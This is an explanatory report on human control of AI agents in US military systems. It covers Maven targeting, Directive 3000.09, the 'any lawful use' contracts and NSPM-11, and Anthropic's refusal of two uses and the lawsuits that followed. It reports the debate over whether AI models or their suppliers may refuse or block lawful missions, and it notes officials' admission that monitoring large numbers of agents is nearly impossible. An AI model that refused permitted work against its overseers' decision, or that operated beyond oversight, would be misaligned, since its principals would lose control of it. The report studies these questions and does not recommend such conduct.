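# Human control of AI agents in weapons and classified military systems

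## AI agents in military systems and the meaning of human control

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort intelligence, plan operations and recommend targets, and a few weapons can choose a target with no person involved. Human control refers to what people must still decide, understand or be able to stop when machines do this work. The essay *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, published in the online law and policy journal Just Security, traces the problem of human control to Israel's Harpy drone, which from the early 1990s could detect enemy radars and attack them by itself.

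The US military now runs general-purpose language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, on its classified networks, and has begun to build AI agents on top of them. In the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran, US forces used a program called the Maven Smart System to help strike more than 1,000 targets, ten times what had been possible before, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington. The US Department of Defense, or the Pentagon, runs these programmes. Since 2025 it has also called itself the Department of War, although only Congress can officially change the name, as Vincent (2026) points out in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*.

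### Weapons, decision support and agents

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage (attack) targets without further intervention by an operator. A missile that steers itself to a building an officer picked is therefore not autonomous in this sense. The Pentagon calls a weapon semi-autonomous if it can engage only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. The definition of an autonomous weapon has barely changed since the policy first appeared in 2012. The original text, which the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) reported at the time, had "human operator" instead of "operator".

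Observers disagree about whether any army has fielded a strike drone that meets the full definition. Russia deployed the V2U in February 2025. Ukrainian intelligence described the drone as autonomous, and it can reportedly find and attack targets after losing all radio contact. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* says that nobody has yet fielded true end-to-end autonomy onboard a drone and that Russia has come closest, but elsewhere it calls the V2U fully autonomous.

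A decision-support system is software that ranks, recommends or plans for a person who formally takes the decision. Maven is the main American example. Such systems can also be used for tasks other than targeting. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, examined how they might help with resupplying artillery units with ammunition and with planning daily air sorties, a process that has run on a 72-hour timeline for decades.

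An AI agent is a system that carries out a task in several steps, using tools and choosing each step itself. If asked which bridges a brigade could cross, a chatbot will write an answer, while an agent might search recent imagery, query a database of load limits, run a route planner and draft a memo, deciding what to do next after each result. When officials speak of agents on a classified network, they are describing where the agents run and which data they can read, but not whether they fill in supply orders or rank targets.

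The categories can overlap. Directive 3000.09 defines an autonomous weapon by the role left to the human, and *Defining Autonomy* concludes that software which picks targets and sends drones to hit them would qualify, even though the software runs on a server. *Defining Autonomy* proposes making this explicit in the definition, so that the policy covers any agent able to select and engage targets, whether the agent is inside a munition or commands one. If that reading is right, a decision-support system can become an autonomous weapon when a force removes the person who approves its recommendations, with no change to any aircraft or missile.

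### One strike, step by step

Suppose US forces are hunting a mobile missile launcher. CSIS combined the Pentagon's public demonstrations of Maven with press reports and unpublished documents from Palantir, the data company that builds the system. These sources show most of what would happen next.

The first step is sensing. Drones, satellites, radars and signals intercepts produce far more material than analysts can look at, and Maven brings it together on one map. In 2024, the US command for the Middle East used 179 data sources in its version. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed the project, recalled that analysts used to spend 97 percent of their time assembling data and 3 percent analysing it. An agent can watch such feeds around the clock, while people can still decide where to point the sensors and which feeds to trust.

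In the next step, identification, a computer-vision model finds a vehicle in the drone video, puts a yellow box around it and labels it. The model does one fixed job, so it is not an agent, and an analyst remains responsible for confirming or rejecting the label. A former technology chief of the project told the journalist Katrina Manson that language models can process thousands of detections and identify patterns over time. In this example, a language model might detect that the same vehicle returns to the same shed every night.

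After a launcher is identified, someone has to nominate it as a target, which means putting it forward for attack with reasons. In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, a set of tools relevant to this step. According to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, the agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn their findings into options for commanders "within seconds", and the network "does not autonomously select or strike targets". Under that description, an officer could write the nomination and use the agent as a research assistant, or the agent could draw up a list from which the officer picks. A human makes the final choice in both cases, but in the second the agent has already determined which objects the officer considers.

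The next step is choosing a weapon. Maven's recommendation algorithm proposes and ranks the aircraft or other assets that could hit the launcher, and the user compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel. The Iran war exposed a gap at this step. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said afterwards that planners needed to compare operations with a 90-day picture of munitions stocks, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026).

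Most people who speak of human control have the approval step in mind. A commander, or an officer with delegated authority, has to judge whether the launcher is a lawful target and whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive. In the demonstrations, the user then orders the strike from the same screen. The whole sequence may now involve far fewer people. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, roughly 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of a celebrated Iraq war targeting cell that had drawn on more than 2,000.

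During the engagement, some missiles fly to coordinates. Earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, a loitering munition (a drone that circles and then dives on its target), could pursue a selected target after losing their data link, although operators mostly piloted them until the final dive. A commander could send an autonomous weapon into an area without selecting this particular launcher as the target, and let the weapon's software choose which vehicle to attack.

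The last step is damage assessment, in which the user watches the effects through the same sensors. An agent could compare images from before and after the strike, judge that the launcher had survived and propose a second strike, which would restart the sequence.

The "loop" in the usual vocabulary is this sequence, and the terms differ in what a person can do about the attack:

- With a human in the loop, nothing hits the launcher until a person approves that engagement.
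- With a human on the loop, the system goes ahead by itself while a person watches and can stop it.
- With a human out of the loop, no person can intervene once the system is active.

Just Security notes that the first arrangement roughly matches the Pentagon's semi-autonomous weapons and the second its "operator-supervised" ones. Both labels describe how a force uses a weapon as much as what the weapon can do. The American company Anduril has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, since the drone can carry out a whole mission alone. But its chief executive said in a 2023 interview that an operator still makes the final call on each target, which puts the human in the loop. New orders might be enough to move such a drone from one category to the other.

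Even when a person clearly approves a target, it can become uncertain whether the approval still applies. Just Security describes a hypothetical brigade that launches a drone swarm at a formation of enemy tanks spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to seek cover. A person selected the formation, so the swarm began as a semi-autonomous weapon. The Pentagon's definitions don't make clear whether the approval still covers a search for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation, or what responsibility the commander bears if the swarm hits something unlawful.

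### Commercial models on classified networks

A classified network is a government computer network for secret data, open only to people with the right clearance. The German broadcaster DW lists three main levels of US classification (confidential, secret and top secret). The Pentagon also gives its cloud systems an "Impact Level" based on the data they may hold. Level 5 is the highest for sensitive but unclassified material, and Level 6 holds data up to secret. Sources differ on Level 7. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) describes it as a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems, while DW says it is for secret data, like Level 6. The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work* doesn't define it.

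Google was an early partner in Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017, but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir took its place. In November 2024, Palantir announced a partnership to bring Anthropic's model, Claude, onto classified networks through Palantir's platform. This made Anthropic the first leading AI developer to deploy models on those networks, and Claude went on to power Maven's language functions.

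On 14 July 2025, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, the maker of the Grok models, to develop "agentic AI workflows across a variety of mission areas", from warfighting and intelligence to business systems. Each contract had a ceiling of $200 million. This is the most the government may spend, and the companies may have received less.

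In early 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out over limits on the use of Claude, and the department went looking for other suppliers. Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering, said that it had been "single-threaded on one vendor" and that fitting a new model into classified systems takes a lot of work. On 1 May 2026 the department announced agreements to deploy AI on its Level 6 and Level 7 networks for "lawful operational use". The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* names eight companies: SpaceX (which by then included xAI), OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Michael said that some of them supply infrastructure, and Reflection, a start-up backed by NVIDIA, had not yet publicly released a model. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some of the companies were still finalising the details, and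 the department did not disclose any payments or say when the models would arrive. The announcement is good evidence of permission and intent, but weak evidence that eight new systems were working with secret data that spring.

### What the usage figures measure

To show how fast AI was spreading, the same release cited GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general AI platform. In five months, more than 1.3 million personnel had used it, entering tens of millions of prompts and deploying "hundreds of thousands of agents". But GenAI.mil is unclassified, and its models are cleared only for Level 5. According to Vincent and to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*, personnel use it for travel forms, logistics, contracting and personnel work. It is unclear from the release's figures how many agents, if any, ran on classified networks or were involved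 in a targeting decision.

A count of agents also doesn't show outsiders how many finished their tasks, how often they erred or whether a person checked the results. Senator Warren (2026), in a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, objected that the department had cited only the quantity of use as evidence of success. The usage counts are also inconsistent. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’ as Pentagon pushes forward* (Harper, 2026) reported that by September officials were citing 1.7 million users in a workforce of 3 million, with about half a million of those users using AI almost daily. Two days after that statement, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported a weekly figure larger than the supposed total. Both figures can be right only if officials were counting different things or the number of users had jumped.

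The number of Maven users rose from a reported 20,000 in May 2025 to more than 100,000 by September 2026, but Maven now also handles logistics and budgets, so not all of them choose targets. The growth matters mainly for supervision. In Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (2026), a Pentagon intelligence security official was enthusiastic about letting people build their own agents, but conceded that tracking how every agent performs is a major challenge and that governing all of them will be nearly impossible.

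### Two standards for human control

US policy requires that weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the phrase was deliberately vague because the right level depends on the weapon's environment. Many other states and campaigners want "meaningful human control", a stricter standard under which a person understands and can direct each use of force. In the launcher example, a commander who knew that an area held only enemy vehicles might meet the American standard by choosing when and where to release an autonomous weapon. Under the stricter standard, someone would have to know what the weapon was about to hit and be able to redirect it. However, states have not agreed on what makes control meaningful, and Just Security describes the two phrases as equally ambiguous.

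Whoever defines human control decides how much of the process a machine may take over. The US government claims that authority, within the law. Anthropic has tried to keep part of it by contract, and OpenAI relies on technical safeguards as well as contract terms. Some members of Congress want to write limits into statute, and many countries want a treaty. Because much of the military's use of AI agents takes place on networks that outsiders cannot see, each of these approaches has to establish both who sets the limit on delegation and how it is enforced.

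## The US government's case for any lawful use

The US executive branch wants the armed forces to be free to use a commercial AI model for any purpose the law permits. An "any lawful use" term in a contract stops the supplier from ruling out particular purposes, even ones it forbids to all its other customers. In the hunt for the missile launcher, the supplier could not object if officers let an agent draw up the target list, or even choose the target, as long as no law forbade it.

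### Why the government and not the supplier

Soldiers already use force under several layers of control. The law of war limits what they may attack, rules of engagement (orders on when they may fire) usually add tighter limits, and every officer answers to a superior, up to the defense secretary and the president. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, describes "an unbroken chain of command and accountability" that begins with the democratic process. Suppliers are outside this chain. Voters cannot remove a company's executives, and the executives seldom know the facts of an operation.

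The argument is also practical, because a commander who plans an operation around a model has to know that it will work. If the supplier can switch the model off, or has trained it to refuse certain tasks, the supplier can block a mission that may be legal. With eight suppliers and eight lists of forbidden uses, a unit's model might determine whether its mission could go ahead. The Pentagon and Anthropic disputed limits of this kind in early 2026.

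This is a good argument against a supplier that could interrupt an operation already under way, but it is weaker against one that states its limits before signing, because the government can then buy from another supplier. It also does not show that the president and the defense secretary should decide alone. Congress is elected too, and some of its members want to write parts of the Pentagon's policy into law.

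The government's other main argument is about rivals. According to NSPM-11, America's competitors use AI and autonomous technology "with little regard for appropriate human oversight or civil liberties". An American limit would bind only American forces, so US troops would be at greater risk if an enemy's systems were faster. "Speed defines victory in the AI era," Emil Michael said in January, as quoted in GovCIO Media & Research's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. But suppliers' terms are unlikely to be the main thing slowing the US military. In *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, a Carnegie Endowment study that used autonomous drones as its test case, Steckler (2026) counted eight separate bottlenecks.

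### Jamming and the speed of attack

A piloted drone needs a radio link to carry video to its operator and commands back. If the enemy jams the link, a drone that must wait for a person's approval can't attack. Onboard software can solve this by finishing the attack alone. *NYT* (2026), a summary of New York Times reporting by the Belarusian news site Charter 97, describes Ukrainian units using drones that resist jamming and need no human help in the final stage. In Operation Spiderweb, the Ukrainian raid on Russian airfields in June 2025, operators picked the final target groups on their screens. According to Just Security, a drone that lost its signal could still adjust its path and carry on.

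In those attacks, a person had chosen the target before the link was lost. The evidence that weapons have chosen their own targets is weaker. A 2021 UN report described possible autonomous attacks by the Kargu-2, a Turkish drone, on supply convoys and retreating fighters in Libya. Some analysts concluded that the drone had been fully autonomous, but its manufacturer disputes this.

A Ukrainian manufacturer has acknowledged a clearer case to New Scientist, according to Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026). In a one-off test near Bakhmut, ten quadcopters flew toward the front with instructions to destroy everything they encountered, and reportedly killed two Russian soldiers. A later Small Wars Journal article (2026) dates the test to around mid-2024 and adds that the drones cut their own communications link before they began to search. Both articles treat the story as unconfirmed, and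 it rests largely on the word of a company that makes such drones.

On 24 August 2026 the New York Times reported that an autonomous Russian drone had killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July. This case has more physical evidence behind it. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary by the independent Russian news outlet, sets out what Ukrainian investigators found in the wreckage of this drone and others like it:

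- The drones carried cameras but had no antennas for contact with an operator. The one that killed the three people flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted any radio signal.
- Each contained an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a minicomputer that costs a few hundred dollars.
- The minicomputer in the drone that hit the petrol station was unencrypted. It held terrain images for navigation, and code that showed which kinds of target the drone had learned to recognise.

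Investigators believe an operator programs such a drone to fly to a particular place, such as a petrol station, where the drone picks its final target, such as propane tanks. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) adds that experts think these were the first deaths Russia had caused without a human in the loop. But the evidence comes from one side in the war, and the wreckage the reporters photographed belonged to two other drones. This would also be a borderline case under the American definitions. If the petrol station counts as the target, then a person selected it and the software chose only the point of impact. The order to destroy everything near Bakhmut can't be read that way, because it named no specific target.

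The drones in Zaporizhzhia support the government's claim that a rival is already testing weapons that jamming can't stop. They also show the drawback of such weapons, since nobody could have called off the attack after launch. As far as the published evidence shows, the software did not malfunction, and it seems to have hit the sort of object its makers had trained it to hit.

The jamming argument is strongest for targets that move, because an operator may be unable to pick them out before the link fails. A semi-autonomous weapon is enough for an airfield, or for a vehicle that the operator has already locked on to, and US policy has long allowed those weapons. The argument also has little to do with the models on the Pentagon's classified networks, because a model in a data centre can't guide a drone that has lost its link.

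Missiles or drones may arrive in such numbers that no person could approve each defensive shot in time. US policy makes an exception for such attacks.

### How Directive 3000.09 works

The current public version of the policy, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), covers a weapon from design to use in battle. It does not apply to cyber tools, unarmed vehicles, mines or any system that is not a weapon.

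A programme office first has to classify its weapon. In a semi-autonomous weapon, software may find, track and identify potential targets, point them out to the operator, rank the selected ones, time the shot and guide the weapon in. The operator still has to select the targets, and a "specific target group" must be a particular one, such as one formation of enemy tanks. A weapon sent to attack any tank of a given model would be autonomous, because that group is too broad. Weapons with a person on the loop, which the directive calls "operator-supervised", also count as autonomous.

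The next step is to check for an exemption. Four kinds of weapon can skip the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, and that fire only at equipment ("materiel")
- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed drones and uncrewed vessels, again by firing only at equipment
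- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force on equipment, such as some forms of electronic attack.

Any other autonomous weapon needs approval from the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff before formal development begins. They must verify that the design lets commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of human judgment and accounts for the risk to anyone who is not a target. The weapon must also be able to complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or request further input from the operator. The officials also need to see a test plan and a preliminary legal review.

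Even exempt weapons must then be tested. Testers must try the weapon in realistic conditions against an adversary who adapts, and look for unanticipated behaviour. If the weapon uses AI, they must confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram it on new data. After the weapon is fielded, software changes require new tests, and the service that owns it must watch for battlefield changes that would make the old results unreliable. However, the directive sets no maximum error rate. Under its definition of failure, unintended engagements should fall to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and officials decide what is acceptable.

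A second senior review comes before fielding, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment in place of the one for research. At this stage, the reviewers need evidence rather than plans. They must confirm that operators have shown they can use the weapon with proper judgment, understand its controls and switch its functions off, and that lawyers have completed a full review. If engineers later change its algorithms substantially, or commanders want to use it against very different targets, the weapon goes through both reviews again. In cases of "urgent military need" the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior reviews, but the waiver clause doesn't cover the separate duties to test the weapon and review its legality.

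None of these steps bans a type of weapon. Michael Horowitz, the official who presented the revision in 2023, told reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense. Even an unsupervised drone that hunts people could win approval if it passed the tests and satisfied the reviewers and their lawyers.

The directive also does not require a human in the loop. The Pentagon misdescribed the text when it stated in 2026 that, under the directive, a human operator has always been in the loop. The senior reviews exist so that officials can approve autonomous weapons, which by definition have nobody in the loop. The exempt defensive systems have at most a person on the loop.

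The statement may be right as a description of what US forces have done so far. In July, Just Security knew of no report that the US had deployed an offensive, fully autonomous weapon, though it said Project Whiplash, an effort to build armed autonomous jet skis, could eventually produce one. According to a 2019 congressional research report cited by Human Rights Watch (2023), no weapon was known to have gone through the senior review. When campaigners asked again in January 2023, an official declined to comment on individual systems. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the Pentagon has never needed the review or has used it in secret.

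The directive requires AI in weapons to comply with the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, under which systems should be traceable, reliable and possible to switch off. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, a congressional watchdog, published a survey of Pentagon projects that included weapons for target recognition. Eisner (2026), in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, reported that, according to officials, projects do not always follow the department's AI guidelines closely. This weakens the claim that existing rules make suppliers' limits unnecessary, though it doesn't prove that anyone broke the directive.

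### The January memorandum

On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Hegseth issued an AI strategy for the department, one of three coordinated memoranda released that day. *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a note to contractors from the law firm Holland & Knight, describes the package as an agenda to adopt AI at wartime speed. The strategy (Department of War, 2026), sent to senior leaders and the heads of the combatant commands, opens with the president's policy of sustaining America's "global Artificial Intelligence (AI) dominance".

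The strategy includes an order that contracts must let the department deploy vendors' models for "any lawful use", according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Vendors could previously try to negotiate a list of exceptions, but now they had to accept contracts without one to do business with the department. Soon afterwards, the Pentagon began to press Anthropic to change its contract. Arms Control Today also takes the order to imply that the department would reassess its own earlier restraints.

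The government's case relies on internal rules to govern the use of force, but in the same month its strategy gave officials broad authority to set internal rules aside. The strategy set up a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and, as GovCIO Media & Research reported, can waive "any non-statutory requirement" that slows the delivery of AI. Directive 3000.09 is a department policy, not a statute, so the board's power, read literally, would cover at least some of the directive's requirements. There is no public evidence that the board has used its power in this way.

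### What NSPM-11 adds

Five months later, NSPM-11 extended the policy to the intelligence agencies and gave it the president's authority. It rescinded and replaced National Security Memorandum-25, the Biden administration's policy on AI in national security, along with the guidance issued under it. In it, the administration blames its predecessors for "undue bureaucracy" and for dangerous dependence on single vendors.

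NSPM-11 does not use the phrase "any lawful use", but it goes further than that phrase would in restricting suppliers. Agencies must ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company has the ability to block, disable or degrade an AI system that US personnel depend on, or to make material changes to it without the government's knowledge and approval. While a contract for any lawful use deals with what a supplier may forbid, this clause covers what a supplier is physically able to do, so a company that had promised never to interfere might still violate it by keeping a working off switch.

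The memorandum also requires agency heads to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" at odds with the new policy. The clause covers subcontractors, so it applies even to a company that supplies its model through another firm's platform, as Anthropic did through Palantir. Agencies may grant exceptions of up to a year when national security requires it, and must report each exception to two of the president's advisers within 30 days. Crowell & Moring, another law firm, expects agencies to turn the memorandum's principles into contract requirements, according to its alert *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026).

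The memorandum's accountability language is more about civil liberties than targeting. It forbids using AI for censorship, ideological bias and "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance", and holds commanders and agency heads responsible for meeting these obligations "at every level of command". *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from the Washington privacy group EPIC, dismisses the passage on rights as lip service. That may be too harsh, since it helps to have a named official who must answer for a violation. But a ban on unlawful surveillance adds nothing to existing law, and the memorandum ends with a standard clause that prevents anyone from enforcing it in court.

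The memorandum requires AI systems to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and results and to "take corrective action as needed". For a weapon, a person on the loop would satisfy this requirement, and so might a person who reviews a drone's strikes afterwards and corrects its software before the next mission.

### The overdue rewrite

NSPM-11 gave the defense secretary 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered annual reviews after that. By early December there was no public report that the Pentagon had issued the new version, though it might have finished it without publishing it. The content of any update is therefore unknown. The president also ordered a classified annex to the memorandum, so some of the policy will stay secret even if the new directive is published.

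The order gives only broad instructions for the new directive, which should ensure the "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command and must be consistent with the rest of the memorandum. The instructions don't require a person to approve each engagement, nor do they require the Pentagon to drop the senior reviews. Crowell & Moring thought the update could radically change the American approach to warfare with AI.

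Outside experts have asked for narrower changes. Just Security wants the Pentagon to explain how tightly defined a "specific target group" has to be and where "agentic warfare" fits among the existing categories. The company Scale AI uses that term for planning and carrying out operations with AI agents. The 2023 directive requires tests of AI in weapons, but it leaves the detailed methods to other guidance and does not address AI outside weapons. *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a report by the Washington news outlet NOTUS, overstates these omissions when it describes the directive as not covering the use of AI or specific protocols for testing it.

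### Autonomous Warfare Command

While the rewrite was overdue, Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, led by a four-star officer, to speed up the adoption of drones and robots. He announced it in a speech at the Marine Corps base in Quantico on 30 September. It would be the military's twelfth combatant command, according to *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* (Peniston, 2026). *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (Oliverio, 2026) reported that its purpose is to get around a purchasing system that can't keep up with the technology.

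In December the command was still a plan. Vincent (2026) obtained a one-page memo, dated 30 November and written by the team setting it up, and reported on it in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The Pentagon intends to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January 2027 and to have the command in initial operation by 1 October 2027. Congress must authorise a new combatant command, and the team was due to discuss the proposed powers with Congress by the end of December. According to the memo, if no legislation follows, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

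Despite the command's name, its approved mission is mostly to work with industry to build and sustain large numbers of affordable "unmanned capabilities". An unmanned drone can still have a pilot on the ground, so the announcement is not evidence that the US has decided to let weapons choose their own targets.

It is unclear who will check the new command's weapons. Hegseth wants the command to have "service-like authorities", meaning some of the Army's or Navy's powers to develop and buy equipment. The 2023 directive makes the heads of the services, of US Special Operations Command and of the defense agencies responsible for testing autonomous weapons and arranging legal reviews. It gives other combatant commanders the more limited duty of using the weapons as approved. If the new command both buys weapons and is judged on how quickly it fields them, the rewritten directive will have to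 specify who tests them.

### How much the word "lawful" rules out

The main objection to the government's position is that "lawful" excludes little when no law covers the conduct. No American statute or treaty specifically prohibits autonomous weapons. The detailed rules are in Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon can rewrite, and one official can waive the senior reviews it requires. A supplier that accepts any lawful use is therefore also accepting whatever the Pentagon may later allow itself to do. The bills that would put the directive into law are partly an attempt to fix this.

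The government can reply that the law of armed conflict covers every attack, including those with weapons nobody had imagined when states wrote the treaties. Forces must distinguish fighters from civilians, take precautions, and call off an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military gain. A commander who released a drone into a crowded market, knowing that it couldn't tell soldiers from shoppers, would break the law even if no statute mentioned drones. Under the directive, the people who authorise, direct or operate an autonomous weapon must all follow the law of war, so they can't hand that duty to the machine.

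A required legal review also supports the reply. Whenever a service plans to buy or modify an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon, lawyers must review whether it is consistent with domestic and international law, even if the weapon is exempt from senior review. General rules of this kind have an advantage over a supplier's ban on a whole category of weapons, because they would prohibit an indiscriminate weapon but allow one that proved better than a human crew at sparing civilians.

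So "any lawful use" does impose limits, but the law of armed conflict mainly governs what an attack may hit and how much harm it may do. It does much less to regulate whether a person or a machine picks the target. If a drone could tell tanks from buses as well as a trained crew, the government's legal argument would give no reason to keep the crew involved. The government may be content with that result. But a contract that permits every lawful use does not guarantee that a person will make the decision to kill, which some people think is necessary however good the software is.

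The weapons reviews also leave out much of the software that this argument is about. An agent that drafts a list of targets for an officer is usually a decision-support system rather than a weapon, so the directive does not cover it. CSIS favours a reading that counts the whole chain of targeting software as a weapon, which would bring such agents under the directive. Until the Pentagon adopts that reading, an agent can influence which target an officer sees first without any of the tests, legal reviews or senior approvals that the directive requires for the weapons it covers.

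## Anthropic's refusal and the court cases

Anthropic holds that a company may sell an AI model to the armed forces and still prohibit certain uses by contract. It agreed to almost every use of Claude that the Pentagon wanted, but refused two. The Pentagon responded by designating the company a supply-chain risk. This designation is a finding that a supplier endangers national security, and it bars the supplier from certain defence work. Anthropic challenged the decision in two courts, and by the autumn of 2026 it had won in one and lost in the other.

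### The two exceptions

On 26 February, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out both exceptions in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). The first is "mass domestic surveillance". Anthropic supports lawful foreign intelligence work, but Amodei argued that AI has changed what a government can do with data about its own people. US agencies can already buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record reveals little, but a model could combine them into a full picture of anyone's life. He wrote that where such surveillance is legal, it is only because the law has not caught up. A promise to obey the law would therefore not have met this objection.

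The second exception is "fully autonomous weapons", which Amodei defined as those that "take humans out of the loop entirely" and automate the selection and engagement of targets. He wrote that these weapons may prove critical for national defence, but objected to using them now because today's leading models are "simply not reliable enough" to power them and the guardrails they would need don't yet exist. Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on making the models more reliable, but the Pentagon had not accepted. Better test results and proper safeguards could in principle remove this objection, but not the objection to mass surveillance, which a more reliable model would only make more effective.

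The weapons exception is narrow. It seems to allow a weapon with a person on the loop, even though Directive 3000.09 counts such a weapon as autonomous, and it does not cover decision support. In the hunt for the missile launcher, Claude could search the imagery, draft the target list and rank the aircraft, as long as a person stayed in the loop for the strike itself.

Anthropic also disclaims any role in military operations. Amodei (2026) wrote in a second statement on 5 March, *Where things stand with the Department of War*, that the exceptions concern "high-level usage areas, and not operational decision-making". The distinction is between a rule both sides know before they sign and a decision about a particular mission.

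Testimony from Emil Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator, makes this distinction less clear. He told a court that, at a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the two limits. This arrangement would have made the limits more flexible, but it would also have given Anthropic a say in an operation, possibly in the middle of an emergency. A fixed ban avoids that problem but allows no exceptions.

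### From contract to ultimatum

The fullest public record of the dispute is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. In it, Judge Rita Lin set out facts that the two sides mostly did not dispute.

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. By January 2026 their terms of use were looser than those for ordinary customers, and allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. But the terms had always prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used the model and had no technical means of enforcing the terms. While the prohibitions were in force, the Pentagon gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and then one of the four AI contracts of July 2025.

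The disagreement began in the autumn of 2025, when Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two. Amodei and Michael exchanged drafts from December, and on 9 January Hegseth made the "any lawful use" term mandatory for the whole department.

Claude's use in a military operation also caused friction. According to Michael, an Anthropic executive had questioned that use while talking to a software vendor. Urwin (2026), in *The Pentagon Has Officially Blacklisted Anthropic. Here’s Why*, traces the open feud to news that the Pentagon had used Claude in the capture of the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. Lin's order does not name the operation, but it records that Amodei told the Pentagon, before any of the sanctions, that Anthropic had no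 objection to Claude's use in it.

The dispute then came to a head within ten days:

- **24 February:** Hegseth met Amodei. He called the company's concerns "understandable" but said other vendors would never hold "any veto power" over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.
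- **26 February:** Amodei published his refusal.
- **27 February:** President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for the Pentagon and others to phase it out. A little over an hour later Hegseth announced the designation on X. He added that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.
- **2 and 3 March:** Michael set out the department's reasons in a four-page memo, and Hegseth signed the formal determination the next day.
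- **4 March:** Anthropic received the letter. That same morning Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."
- **5 March:** The Pentagon's chief information officer ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

Amodei called Hegseth's two threats contradictory because one treated Claude as a danger and the other treated it as essential. They are not quite contradictory, since an unreliable supplier may be most dangerous to a department that depends on its product. But forcing Anthropic to keep supplying Claude would have been an odd response if officials feared that the company would sabotage it.

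### Two designations under two laws

Hegseth made the designations under two separate laws, so there are two cases. The letter that Amodei described on 5 March cited section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code, which covers the armed forces. In its brief to the appeals court, Anthropic (2026) said it was challenging a different designation there, made under section 4713 of title 41. That section is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 and covers federal purchasing more widely. Challenges to designations under section 4713 must go directly to the US Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit (the D.C. Circuit), so Anthropic filed suits in both Washington and California on 9 March.

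| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct creates the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
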